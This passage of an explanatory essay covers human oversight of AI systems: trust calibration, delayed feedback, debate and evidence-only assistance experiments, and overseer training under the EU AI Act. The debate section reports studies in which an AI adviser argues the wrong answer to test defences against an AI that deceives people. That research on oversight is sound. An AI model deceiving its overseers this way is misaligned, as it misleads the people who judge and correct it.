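|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Almost everyone adapted to confidence that was too high or too low. When the confidence was reversed, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials.

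The researchers could reproduce most of this learning with a simple rule:

change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected chance that the AI is right)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A user who expected an 80% chance that the AI was right lowers her trust by 0.8 times the learning rate after a mistake and raises it by 0.2 times the learning rate after a right answer. A similar rule adjusts how much weight she gives to the AI's confidence.

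Learning was easier in this experiment than it usually is. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.998. The AI was also wrong half the time, so people saw around 25 mistakes in 50 trials. Someone overseeing an AI that makes one mistake in 100 would need about 2,500 cases to see as many.

### When the right answer comes late or never

The learning rule needs an outcome, and overseers often don't get one. A doctor may have to wait months to find out whether an AI's diagnosis was right, and by then she may have forgotten how confident the AI was. A bank that follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An overseer who can't fully check a proof or program written by an AI may never know whether she was right to approve it.

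Judging the AI in such cases by how often it agrees with the overseer has the same flaw as letting an AI mark a user's answers. If the overseer who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 90% of the time make unrelated mistakes, they agree on only 66% of the questions. If she takes that figure as the AI's accuracy, she will think she is better than the AI and overrule it when she shouldn't. If they share many of their mistakes, she will trust it too much.

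One remedy is to mix in cases whose answers the organization already knows, so that overseers get some prompt, reliable feedback. This works only if the known cases resemble the rest. An overseer who learns where an AI fails on short programs may not recognize its failures on long ones.

### Debates between AIs

When people can't check an answer themselves, an AI might help them judge it. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

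*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 19 people, mostly student debaters. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could show the judge short quotations. In other sessions, the judge heard from a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges stated probabilities throughout and learned the right answer afterward.

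| | Sessions | Right answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between AIs | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| One AI adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were best calibrated when people debated, but this may partly reflect the larger number of sessions in that condition, since chance inflates measured calibration error more in smaller samples. Judges were still overconfident after these debates. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. The AI debaters, versions of GPT-4, made little difference, partly because they were poor at finding useful quotations and at arguing for wrong answers.

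A later experiment with AI debaters had a clearer result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two debating AIs or a single AI adviser. The adviser again argued for the wrong side half the time.

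Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61% to 60%. The Brier score for the final judgments was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Better accuracy explains only part of this difference. A judge who always gave the overall accuracy as her confidence would score 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. The actual scores were worse than these by only 0.02 after debates and by almost 0.10 after sessions with one adviser. Debate therefore seems to have limited the harm from overconfidence without making the judges' confidence especially informative.

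Debate may also make the result depend less on who is judging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), accuracy and Brier scores varied less among 21 human judges when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser. The difference arose because judges varied greatly in how well they coped with an adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

All three experiments compared debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time. This is a sensible way to prepare for an AI that tries to deceive people, but debate would look less useful if compared with an ordinary assistant that is usually right. None of the three shows whether watching debates makes people better at judging on their own afterwards.

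### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help a judge by showing the evidence it found, with or without its own opinion. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences their fact-checking AI was least sure about. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73% of the time, and raters without help 69%. No other kind of help clearly improved accuracy.

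The reason is how people responded when the AI was wrong. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only its evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64% and 62%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a human rater.

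The value of the help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters had become considerably more accurate, and the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. Because raters gave verdicts instead of probabilities, we can't tell from these experiments whether any kind of help improved their calibration.

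### Article 14 and the training it might require

European law will soon require the makers of some AI systems to address overreliance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The Act particularly mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

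The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning. In Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiment, warnings about overconfidence lowered people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning about automation bias could likewise make overseers reject more of an AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right.

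Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide when to disregard or reverse it. To do this, they need to know where the AI fails. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Training for this could follow the same steps as an AI coach, using past cases from the overseer's own work with independently checked answers. The main addition is that she would also estimate the chance that the AI was right, and her report would cover the AI's record on different kinds of case as well as her own. The training would need to include more AI failures than she would normally see, so that she has enough to learn from. She should also learn the normal failure rate, so that she doesn't expect as many mistakes in her actual work.

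None of the experiments above tested such a course, but an organization could test one on its own staff. Some weeks after the course, it could mix cases with known answers into their ordinary work, with the AI wrong on these cases as often as it usually is, and record how often staff were right when they overruled it. On two-option questions where all mistakes are equally bad, overruling the AI helps only if the overseer is right more than half the time. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from chance would take about 100 overruled answers. An overseer who was right on only 40 of those 100 would do better to defer to the AI.
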